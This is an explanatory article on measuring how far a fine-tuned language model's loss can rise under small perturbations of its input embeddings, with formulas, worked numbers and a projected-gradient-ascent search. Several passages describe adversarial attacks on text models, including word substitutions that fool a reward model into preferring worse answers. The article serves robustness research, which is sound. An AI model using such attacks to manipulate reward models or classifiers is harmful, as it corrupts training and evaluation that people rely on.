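# Measuring the local robustness of fine-tuned language models by the largest loss increase near an input's embedding

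## Embeddings, fine-tuning and small perturbations

The local robustness of a model is how steady its output stays when its input changes slightly. For a language model trained to label texts, one way to measure it is to shift the numbers that represent a text by a small, limited amount and find the largest resulting rise in the model's loss (its numerical error), called the maximum loss increase. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *FreeLB* to compare language models they had trained in different ways.

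Accuracy, the share of texts that a model labels correctly, depends only on the model's answers for those exact texts. The maximum loss increase measures how much the model's loss can rise near a text's embedding. Two of the models that Zhu and colleagues trained had the same accuracy on one task, 91.17%, but different maximum loss increases.

### From text to an embedding matrix

A language model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which much of this literature builds on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss increase in RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a retrained version of BERT with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. That vocabulary is built from bytes, so it covers any text without a placeholder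 for unknown words.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two main BERT models and 1,024 in the larger. Zhu and colleagues write the lookup of a text's embeddings as X = VZ, where V is the table of all embeddings and Z has one column per token of the text. Each column is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The product X is a matrix containing the embedding of each token in the text, in order. For a 20-token sentence in the larger model, X has 20,480 entries.

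BERT adds two more vectors to each embedding, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to when the input is a pair. Zhu and colleagues perturb only X, not these vectors.

RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each vector in X has only about that many values that correspond to a token. All other points in the 1,024-dimensional space correspond to no text. The model can still compute an output for them, and the measure depends on this.

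### Fine-tuning and cross-entropy loss

Developers train such a model in two stages. Pre-training uses large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT's main pre-training task is to predict a selected 15% of the tokens, most of which are masked. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters, adds an output layer with a score for each possible label, and adjusts all the parameters, including the embeddings, on labelled examples of one task. This takes much less computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each of their main benchmark tasks, and estimated that any result in their paper could be replicated from the pre-trained model within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, AI hardware that Google rents out.

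One pre-trained model can therefore produce many different fine-tuned models, depending on the order of the training data, the starting values of the output layer or the training method. These models can differ greatly when the dataset is small. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best run.

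The tasks on which Zhu and colleagues compared loss increases are of this small kind. They come from a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled, and each has two possible labels:

- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) asks whether one sentence follows from another, with about 2,500 training examples from news and Wikipedia.
- CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) asks whether a sentence is grammatical English, with about 8,500 training examples from books and articles on linguistics.
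- MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) asks whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples.

Training needs a number that falls as the answers improve, and for classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the second sentence of an RTE pair follows from the first, and the model gives the label "entailment" a raw score, or logit, of 2 and the other label a logit of 0. Each label's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over both labels, so the correct label gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.127. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of the correct label, and it grows without limit as that label's probability approaches 0.

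The logit margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so in this example it is 2. A positive margin means a correct answer. With two labels the margin m fixes the loss completely, through the formula ln(1 + e^(−m)):

| Logit margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
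| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

If a small change to the input cuts the margin from 2 to 1, the loss more than doubles, but accuracy does not change because the predicted label is still correct. The size of the loss increase also depends on the starting margin. A drop of one unit adds 0.186 to the loss at a margin of 2 but only 0.0006 at a margin of 8. A very confident model can therefore show a tiny loss increase even when its scores move as much as those of a less confident model.

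### Adversarial examples in images and in text

Interest in small input changes began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause a second network trained on different data to misclassify the image. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

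Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial examples with a single gradient computation. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and changed each pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. An ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave their example picture.

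Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size w, then moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × w × n. With ε = 0.007 and w = 0.01, the increase is 0.7 for 10,000 inputs and 7 for 100,000, though each input moves by the same amount in both cases. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because it raises the score through some inputs and lowers it through others.

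Small perturbations are easy to make in images because a pixel value can change very slightly without altering the picture's content. Text doesn't allow such slight changes, and even a small edit can alter its meaning. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) give the example of replacing a letter in the word "robust" or swapping the word for a near-synonym. Neither edit is guaranteed to raise the loss, so an attacker has to try combinations of edits. A sentence of m words with n substitutes each has (n + 1)^m combinations, or about 7 × 10^20 for twenty words with ten substitutes each.

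The second difficulty is that editing the text can change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that without human judges it is unclear how to edit words or characters while keeping the answer the same, since the meaning of each word depends on its context. In CoLA, for example, dropping one letter from "The cat sleeps" gives "The cat sleep", which changes the correct answer from grammatical to ungrammatical, so a model that changes its answer accordingly has made no mistake.

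Attacks on text still work, but they take a lot of computation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked several kinds of model, including a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers during its training. They took answers that human raters or a benchmark had marked as worse and replaced words with alternatives that another language model proposed as plausible in context. Against a reward model without any special defence, 99.3% of these attacks raised the worse answer's score above the better one's. The attacks took 49 steps on average, and each step scored up to 256 candidate texts.

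### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the perturbation to the embeddings instead of searching over words. They noted that an embedding, unlike a one-hot vector, can change by a small amount because it is a list of real numbers.

This brings the gradient back into use. The loss is a smooth enough function of X for backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during ordinary training, to yield its gradient G with respect to X as well. G has one entry for each entry of X. Let δ be the perturbation, a matrix of the same shape as X, and let its norm ‖δ‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm may not exceed a radius ε, and if the loss were a straight slope around X, the most damaging choice would be

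δ = ε G / ‖G‖,

and it would raise the loss by ε‖G‖. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to find it, for all 20,480 entries at once. Real losses curve, so this single step gives only an approximation, and a careful measurement repeats it many times.

The drawback is that X + δ generally doesn't correspond to any text. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to make the classifier smoother, which they hoped would improve results on ordinary text. They did not offer it as a defence, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

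In two recent studies, the perturbed inputs stayed closest to the original text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a very small BERT model and let each entry of X change by at most 0.001 to 0.002. They estimate that this is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap, so the original is the only real text in the neighbourhood. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that perturbed embeddings had moved noticeably but still mapped back to the original tokens when each was matched to the token with the most similar embedding.

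In *FreeLB*, Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-based adversary strictly stronger than a text-based one, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit of the text can. It can move in more directions, but the claim is doubtful once distance is considered. When the radius is a few per cent of the way to the nearest token, even the mildest one-word swap lies outside the neighbourhood, so a search inside it cannot find that swap. Inserting a word is out of reach at any radius, since it adds a vector to X. Altinisik and colleagues write that how to translate embedding perturbations into text needs more research.

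A perturbation of fixed size could also be harmless to a model simply because its embeddings are very large. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard mean and variance. Zhu and colleagues do not require that, so the same radius can allow a large perturbation relative to the embeddings in one model and a small one in another. Stating the radius as a fraction of the norm of X is one way to correct for this.

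### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training exposes a model during training to perturbations chosen to raise its loss, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in a form that has since become standard. They worked on images. Zhu and colleagues carry the form over to embeddings:

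min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, f_θ the model, y the correct label, L the loss, and E the average over texts and their labels. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the radius that gives the highest loss on one text, with the model held fixed. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst losses. Mądry and colleagues describe the inner problem as attacking a given network and the outer problem as training a robust one.

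Training against the worst perturbation makes a network much more robust than training against an average one. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% or more, while training a somewhat larger network on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

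The formula also assumes that the label y stays the same for every δ within the radius. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose the allowed perturbations to reflect what looks similar to a person, and anyone can check the result by eye, but nobody can read a perturbed embedding. Zhu and colleagues keep the norm small to preserve the meaning and assume that the prediction should then stay the same. This seems reasonable when the original token's embedding is still by far the nearest to the perturbed one, and less so as the radius grows.

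One can also solve the inner maximization problem on its own after fine-tuning, with the parameters fixed. This works for any text with a known label and for a model trained by any method. The maximum loss increase is the highest loss within the radius minus the clean loss, which is the loss at X itself.

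## What the maximum loss increase measures

For one labelled text, Zhu and colleagues define the maximum loss increase as

ΔL_max(X, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) − L(f(X), y)

X, δ, y and L mean the same as in the adversarial training formula, and f is the fine-tuned model with its parameters held fixed. The embedding neighbourhood of X is the set of all perturbed inputs X + δ within radius ε of X.

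The maximum loss increase is never negative, because the neighbourhood includes X itself, and it never falls when ε grows. With cross-entropy loss, an increase of ΔL means that the correct label's probability has shrunk by a factor of e^ΔL. An increase of 0.01 lowers the probability by about 1%, and an increase of 0.693 halves it. The increase is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

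The definition assumes that f always gives the same output for the same input. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, breaks this assumption. Zhu and colleagues point out that with dropout on, each step of a search is computed on a different network, so dropout has to be off when measuring a finished model.

No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so published values come from a search by projected gradient ascent. Two approximations still show what makes the maximum large or small.

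### Gradient and curvature

Near X, the loss is approximately a straight slope:

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + ⟨G, δ⟩

G is again the gradient, and ⟨G, δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖G‖ × ‖δ‖, so the first-order estimate of ΔL_max is ε‖G‖. For a 20-token text, a random perturbation of the same norm typically changes the loss by only about ε‖G‖/143, where 143 is the square root of the number of dimensions, 20,480.

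Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, add the next term of the expansion, which accounts for curvature:

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + ⟨G, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ

In this term, δ is one long vector, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of X. If the largest eigenvalue λ of H is positive, the right-hand side exceeds L(X) by at most ε‖G‖ + ½ε²λ. It reaches this bound when the gradient points in the direction of strongest upward curvature. Doubling the radius doubles the gradient part but quadruples the curvature part, so the first-order estimate gets worse as the neighbourhood grows.

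For a 20-token text, H has about 419 million entries, so Ma and colleagues avoid computing it in full. They need only the product of H with a chosen vector z. To approximate this product, they compute the gradient at the input and again a small step h away along z, then divide the difference by h.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) define γ as the largest gap between the actual loss and the straight-line prediction anywhere in the neighbourhood. They prove that a perturbation δ within the radius changes the loss by at most |⟨G, δ⟩| + γ. ΔL_max therefore lies within γ of the first-order estimate, ε‖G‖.

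Qin and colleagues' measurements come from image classifiers, but they show how much γ can vary. It was around 10 in networks trained against perturbations from one or two search steps, and around 0.1 in networks trained against four or more. An error of 10 makes the gradient estimate useless, since assigning equal probability to two labels gives a loss of only 0.693. Finding γ also requires its own search, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 steps, so it is useful for checking the gradient estimate but doesn't reduce computation.

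### A linear classifier with two labels

For a linear classifier with two labels, the maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the logit margin of the correct label is m = w·x + b, where x is the input, w a vector of weights and b a constant. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, and the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖, which happens when δ points directly against w. Since the loss always rises as the margin falls, this perturbation is also the one that maximises the loss:

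ΔL_max = ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖)) − ln(1 + e^(−m))

If w = (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16). It lowers the margin by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1 for every input.

Ma and colleagues work out the two approximations for this kind of model. If p is the probability of the correct label, the gradient has norm (1 − p)‖w‖ and the curvature along w is p(1 − p)‖w‖². For the example, this gives:

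| Clean margin | First-order estimate | With curvature | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 | 0.0114 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.380 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.829 | 0.814 |

At a margin of 5, the first-order estimate from the gradient is less than 60% of the true increase. For confident predictions, the shortfall depends almost entirely on how far the margin drops. A drop of 1 makes the true increase about 1.7 times the estimate, and a drop of 3 makes it more than six times as large. The estimate is too low because the gradient is computed where the model is confident and the loss curve is nearly flat, while the curve steepens toward the decision boundary, the set of inputs where both labels score equally.

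The Hessian has the same weakness, because p(1 − p) is also close to zero when the model is confident. Ma and colleagues therefore move part of the way towards higher loss before computing both.

### The effect of confidence

The worst perturbation in the example lowers every margin by 1, but the loss rises 33 times as much from a starting margin of 1 as from a starting margin of 5.

Deep networks behave the same way. For any model with two labels, the norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p) times the norm of the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the correct label and the margin is the difference between the two labels' scores. If p is 0.999, the first-order estimate of the loss increase is a thousandth of the first-order estimate of the change in the margin.

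Training can also change a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. In the example, doubling w and b doubles every margin but leaves every prediction the same. For an input with an original margin of 5, the margin becomes 10 and the perturbation lowers it by 2, so the loss increase falls from 0.0114 to 0.0003. For an input with an original margin of 1, the loss increase rises from 0.380 to 0.566. Neither change means that the classifier has become more or less resistant to errors, because the distance to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖, stays at 1 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this distance as a normalised margin.

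Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found a related effect in attacks on text. They took a classifier of film reviews with 89% accuracy and divided its logits by a small constant, called the temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. This did not change the predicted label for any text. Accuracy under one word-substitution attack nevertheless rose from 20% to 59%, because the attack relied on detecting small falls in confidence and could no longer do so.

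In their case, the search missed adversarial texts that still existed. With ΔL_max, confidence also changes the true maximum, so even a perfect search would not remove the effect. Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature before any robustness test, which seems sensible here too. They also found that normalising the gradient, a common step in adversarial training, can push confidence to almost 100% as a side effect. So two training methods may differ in ΔL_max partly because one produces more confident models.

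The spread of published values is consistent with this. For ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa on RTE, Zhu and colleagues report a median increase of 0.00051 over 227 texts, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A deviation that large requires the loss on at least one text to have risen by about 3 or more. The median reflects the majority of texts, which the model classifies confidently, and gives almost no information about the few near a decision boundary, which would dominate a mean.

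Reporting the drop in the logit margin alongside the loss increase would help, because the drop removes the effect of an example's starting margin. In the linear example, the drop is 1 at every margin. It still depends on the model's overall temperature, since it doubles when all the logits double.

### One limit for the text or one for each token

Zhu and colleagues set a single limit on the norm of δ for the whole text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose embeddings each have norm 1. Then ‖X‖ is 10, and a radius of 1% of ‖X‖ is 0.1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each token's embedding by 0.01, or 1% of its norm. But the whole perturbation can also fall on one token, whose embedding then moves by 10% of its norm. In a text of 400 such tokens, a single embedding could move by 20%. The same percentage therefore allows larger changes to a single token in longer texts.

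The alternative is to limit each token's perturbation separately. With a limit of 0.01 per token in the 100-token text, the total norm still cannot exceed 0.1, so the single limit allows every perturbation that the separate limits allow. ΔL_max under the separate limits is therefore never larger than under the single limit. The two first-order estimates agree when the loss depends equally on all tokens, but the estimate under the single limit is ten times as large when the loss depends on only one token.

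In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) adversarially trained GPT-2 Small, a model that generates text, letting each token move by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average token norm. If every token moves by 10% of its norm, the total perturbation is 10% of ‖X‖, so these neighbourhoods are far larger than one with a radius of 1% of ‖X‖.

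Li and Qiu (2020) object in *TAVAT* that a single limit ignores which tokens matter for the task, and their training method allows larger perturbations to tokens with larger gradients. This is not a very convincing criticism of the measure, because the first-order worst perturbation under a single limit already moves each token in proportion to its gradient. A better argument for separate limits is that they prevent the whole perturbation from going to one token. A single limit suits testing whether the model has a weak spot anywhere in the text, while separate limits suit testing how slight errors in all the embeddings affect it.

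Some researchers instead limit the absolute value of each entry of δ to ε. The first-order estimate is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as Ma and colleagues show. The whole perturbation can be much larger than ε. If each of 20,480 entries may change by 0.001, the Euclidean norm of δ can reach 0.143.

One can judge whether a radius per entry is small by comparing it with the distances between token embeddings. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 30,522 tokens of their very small BERT model, taking the largest difference in any single entry as the distance between two embeddings. For the median token, the nearest other token was 0.106 away, and the radii they used are 1–2% of that. These figures hold only for that model, since embeddings differ in size between models.

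None of these limits takes meaning into account. *The King is Naked* (2021) criticises them for treating every dimension of an embedding as equally important, although some directions may separate words with different meanings and others may hardly matter. A large ΔL_max could therefore come from a direction in which the model should be sensitive. This is hard to rule out because no one can reliably tell which directions carry meaning, but it is less of a concern when the radius is well below the distance to the nearest token.

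### Absolute and relative radii

The linear example shows that perturbations within a fixed radius can have little effect when embeddings are large. If we multiply every input x by 10 and divide w by 10, all scores stay the same, but a perturbation of norm 0.2 now lowers the margin by only 0.1, and the loss increase at a margin of 5 falls from 0.0114 to 0.0007.

In transformers, the family of networks to which BERT and GPT-2 belong, this can happen without any change to the weights after the embeddings. The reason is layer normalisation, which *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes as

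LN(x) = √d × Cx / ‖Cx‖

where d is the number of entries in x and C subtracts the average of the entries from each of them. Multiplying x by a positive constant c multiplies both Cx and its norm by c, so the result stays the same. If such a layer receives the embeddings directly, then f(cX) = f(X), and f(cX + δ) = f(X + δ/c). With an absolute radius this gives

ΔL_max(cX, ε) = ΔL_max(X, ε/c)

so the rescaled model appears more robust although it behaves identically on every text. With a relative radius, a fixed fraction of ‖X‖, the neighbourhood grows along with the embeddings and ΔL_max doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues used both kinds. They trained with absolute radii, for example 0.15 on RTE and 0.4 on MRPC, and used 1% of ‖X‖ when they checked that their search gave consistent results.

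This argument holds only partly for real models. BERT adds the position and sentence vectors to each embedding before the normalisation layer, so the cancellation is exact only if those vectors grow by the same factor. GPT-2 departs from the argument further because each layer normalises a copy of its input and adds its result to the unnormalised original. A very large embedding would therefore make the later layers' additions negligible. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that a small model without these additions easily learned to ignore the scale of its input, whereas the additions introduced a dependence on scale in a full transformer.

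A relative radius can mislead too. Adding the same number to every entry of an embedding doesn't change LN(x), because C subtracts it, but it usually increases ‖X‖, which widens the neighbourhood. Models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation without the subtraction, don't have this problem, though *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that its output is also unaffected by the scale of its input. For models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, the type of radius probably matters little as long as their embeddings have stayed about the same size, which can be checked quickly by comparing the average token norm in each model.

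### Which vectors may move

Like Zhu and colleagues, Elimadi moves only the token embeddings, and also keeps the special token that marks the end of a text fixed.

Special tokens matter here because they occur in every text and carry no content of their own. In BERT, the output layer takes as input the final vector of a special token at the start of the text. If the search is allowed to move that token's embedding, it can target the position used for the prediction, and the resulting ΔL_max contains less information about the words. Zhu and colleagues describe no exception for such tokens. Both δ and ‖X‖ should exclude padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, or a text's radius could depend on the other texts in its batch.

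In multiple-choice tasks, the model scores each answer in a separate input, so we must also decide whether to perturb these inputs separately or together. When training on such tasks, Zhu and colleagues joined the embeddings of all the question–answer pairs and perturbed them together. With five answers of similar length, ‖X‖ is then about 2.2 times the norm of a single pair, and the whole perturbation may be applied to just one pair.

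### The model's own output in place of the label

ΔL_max needs the correct label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced a version that does without it, so that training could also use unlabelled data. It compares the model's output probabilities before and after the perturbation through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all labels k of p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

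Here p_k is the probability of label k on the clean text, and q_k is its probability after the perturbation. The measure is the largest value of this sum within the radius.

In the KL divergence, the term ln(p_k / q_k) is the amount by which the loss would rise if k were the correct label. The KL divergence is therefore the average of the loss increases for all possible labels, weighted by the model's clean probabilities.

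This average has no first-order term, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so the weighted rises and falls cancel for a very small perturbation. That leaves the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of the KL divergence. Its maximum is ½ε²λ, where λ is again the largest eigenvalue. Halving a small radius therefore cuts the KL version to about a quarter, but cuts ΔL_max only to about half. A gradient search must also start slightly away from X, because the gradient at X is zero. For text classifiers, Miyato and colleagues add a small random vector to the embeddings, compute the gradient there and take a single step.

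The curvature term is the same for δ and −δ, so it cannot show which of the two is worse. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) prove in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* that, in a linear classifier with two labels, the worst small perturbation points towards the decision boundary. In the worked example with a margin of 5, the curvature estimate is 0.0033 in both directions, but the actual divergence is 0.0047 towards the boundary and 0.0025 away from it. Kim and colleagues try both signs and keep the larger value.

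The maximum KL divergence doesn't use the label, but it still depends on the model's confidence. In the example, it is 0.111 at a margin of 1, about 23 times its value at a margin of 5. It differs most from ΔL_max on texts that the model gets confidently wrong. At a margin of −5, ΔL_max is 0.996, because the loss grows almost one for one as the margin becomes more negative. The maximum KL divergence is again only 0.0047, because the output probabilities hardly change. The KL version measures how much the output probabilities can change, whether or not the prediction is correct, while ΔL_max measures how much the loss can increase, so the two aren't interchangeable in an evaluation that includes misclassified texts.

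In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) brought the label-free approach to fine-tuning pre-trained language models. They add the KL divergences in both directions, KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), so that neither output serves as the reference. When the model predicts a number, such as how similar two sentences are, they use the squared difference between the predictions. They let each entry of X change by at most 0.00001. For a 20-token text in the larger RoBERTa model, this limits the norm of the whole perturbation to about 0.0014, roughly a hundredth of the 0.15 that Zhu and colleagues used in training on RTE. Because the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the radius, values at such different radii are not directly comparable.

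### Models that generate text

A classifier has one loss per text, but a model that generates text has one for every token it predicts. The loss of the whole text can be their sum or their average. For a given text, both give the same worst perturbation, since the average is just the sum divided by a constant, but the measured increase differs. If a perturbation raises the loss on one token by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the sum rises by 2 whatever the text's length, while the average rises by 0.04 in a text of 50 predicted tokens and by 0.004 in a text of 500. Summing tends to make long texts look fragile, and averaging can hide a serious error on a single token.

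The effect of a change also depends on its position, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Changing an early embedding can affect all the later predictions, while changing the last one affects only the prediction that follows it.

Elimadi applied the measure to GPT-2 Small after further training on a billion tokens of web text. The attack raised the next-token loss by 1.642 nats in the ordinarily trained model and by 0.362 nats in the most robust of the adversarially trained versions. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. The attack multiplied perplexity by about 5.2 in the first model and 1.4 in the second.

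*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) reports the ratio of perplexity on perturbed embeddings to perplexity on clean ones. The logarithm of this ratio is the loss increase. Because the perturbations are random, this increase can be far below the maximum at the same radius.

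## Finding the maximum by projected gradient ascent

Because the loss surface curves, the direction that raises the loss fastest changes on the way out from X. Projected gradient ascent therefore takes many short steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it leaves the embedding neighbourhood. Most papers call the method PGD, for projected gradient descent, even when it goes uphill. Zhu and colleagues write one step as

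δ_new = Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at the current point, α is the step size, and Π returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. The whole measurement for one text looks like this:

```
clean = loss(X)                        # dropout off
best  = clean
repeat R times:                        # restarts
    δ = random perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
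    best = max(best, loss(X + δ))
    repeat K times:                    # steps
        g = gradient of loss(X + δ) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α * g / ‖g‖
        if ‖δ‖ > ε:
            δ = ε * δ / ‖δ‖            # projection
        best = max(best, loss(X + δ))
return best - clean
```

The starting point is the only random part of the procedure, so restarts from the same point would follow the same path. In their training algorithm, Zhu and colleagues draw each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε and divide it by the square root of the number of entries. The resulting start always lies within the ball, and for a 20,480-entry perturbation its norm is almost always close to 0.58ε.

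Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, with the parameters fixed. Dividing g by its norm gives every step the length α, however steep or flat the loss is. For a limit on the Euclidean norm, the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer, without changing its direction. Keeping track of the highest loss takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass at each point already computes the loss. The last point of each run needs an extra forward pass, which is easy to forget.

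### Four steps by hand

Suppose the embedding had only two entries, so that δ = (a, b), and the loss around it were

L(a, b) = 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.5b²

The clean loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1 + b). The radius is 1, the step size is 0.5 and the random start is (0, 0.3).

The gradient at the start is (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5. Dividing by the norm gives (0.6, 0.8), and the first step is half of that, (0.3, 0.4). The new point, (0.3, 0.7), has norm 0.762, so it needs no projection. The gradient there is (0.3, 0.8), and the second step leads to (0.476, 1.168), which has norm 1.261. This point is outside the ball, so the projection divides both entries by 1.261, giving (0.377, 0.926).

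| Step | Gradient used | Before projection | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0.3) | 0.075 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.300, 0.700) | (0.300, 0.700) | 0.405 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.476, 1.168) | (0.377, 0.926) | 0.635 |
| 3 | (0.3, 1.026) | (0.517, 1.406) | (0.345, 0.938) | 0.638 |
| 4 | (0.3, 1.038) | (0.484, 1.419) | (0.323, 0.946) | 0.639 |

The true maximum is 0.641, at about (0.272, 0.962), so four steps come within 0.3% of it. The first-order estimate, ε times the norm of the gradient at (0, 0), is 0.316, which is less than half the true maximum.

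A start at (0, −0.5) leads to a lower local maximum. The first step reaches (0.3, −0.9), and the second, after projection, reaches (0.328, −0.945), where the loss has risen by 0.450. Further steps hardly change this because the point is next to the local maximum, where the loss is higher than at every nearby point in the ball. Only another restart can reach the higher maximum on the other side.

### Why the result is a lower bound

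Apart from rounding errors, the search returns a lower bound on ΔL_max, because every loss it records belongs to a point in the neighbourhood and so cannot exceed the maximum there. More steps or restarts can raise this bound towards the true value.

If the search finds a rise of 2, the loss can rise by at least 2. If it finds a rise of only 0.001, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a larger rise, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the two. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, warn that a search that fails to reach the worst input may give a false sense of security. Ruling out a larger rise requires a certified upper bound, which other methods provide.

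This underestimation is a bigger problem when comparing models than when measuring one. The median over many texts is still a lower bound on the true median, but the difference between two models' medians may be larger or smaller than the true difference. If training has made one model's loss surface harder to climb, gradient ascent underestimates that model's maximum by more, and the model can look more robust when it is not.

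### Errors that weaken the search

Leaving dropout on makes the steps less reliable and breaks the lower bound. Keeping the highest of 2,000 noisy losses favours points where dropout disabled useful parts of the network, and the result can exceed any loss the finished model would produce. To check for this, one can compute the loss twice on the same input and see whether the values agree. During training, when dropout stays on, Zhu and colleagues disable the same parts at every step of a search. This raised their median scores by 0.5 points on MRPC, 1.0 on RTE and 1.8 on CoLA, compared with a fresh choice at each step.

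Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples returned the last point of the path, even when an earlier point had been more successful. For one published defence with a very uneven loss surface, the original evaluation had discarded a successful attack this way on 23% of the test images. Anyone measuring ΔL_max with library code should check which point it returns.

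Projected gradient ascent can miss the worst point if its steps are too small to cross the ball. K steps of length α cover a distance of at most Kα, and the worst point may be up to 2ε from the start, on the far side of the ball. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions, with limits of up to 0.30 on the change to each input feature, and averaged its accuracy over those limits. The average was 0.713 after a single step of full length, 0.761 after ten steps of 0.01, and 0.679 after ten steps of 0.05. They attribute the weaker result from ten steps of 0.01 to repeated projection at small limits, but it seems enough to note that those steps cover only 0.10 and cannot reach a limit of 0.30. The step size of 0.005 that Zhu and colleagues used avoids this problem, because crossing a ball of radius 0.15 takes 60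 steps and they took 2,000.

The search may never settle at a maximum, because normalised steps do not get shorter near it. Suppose the loss along a line peaks at 0.6 and falls off equally on both sides, and the step size is 0.5. Starting from 0.4, the search alternates between 0.9 and 0.4 and never gets closer than 0.2 to the peak. This matters less when the maximum lies on the surface of the ball, as in the worked example. There the gradient points straight outwards, so the projection cancels the step and the search can stay in place.

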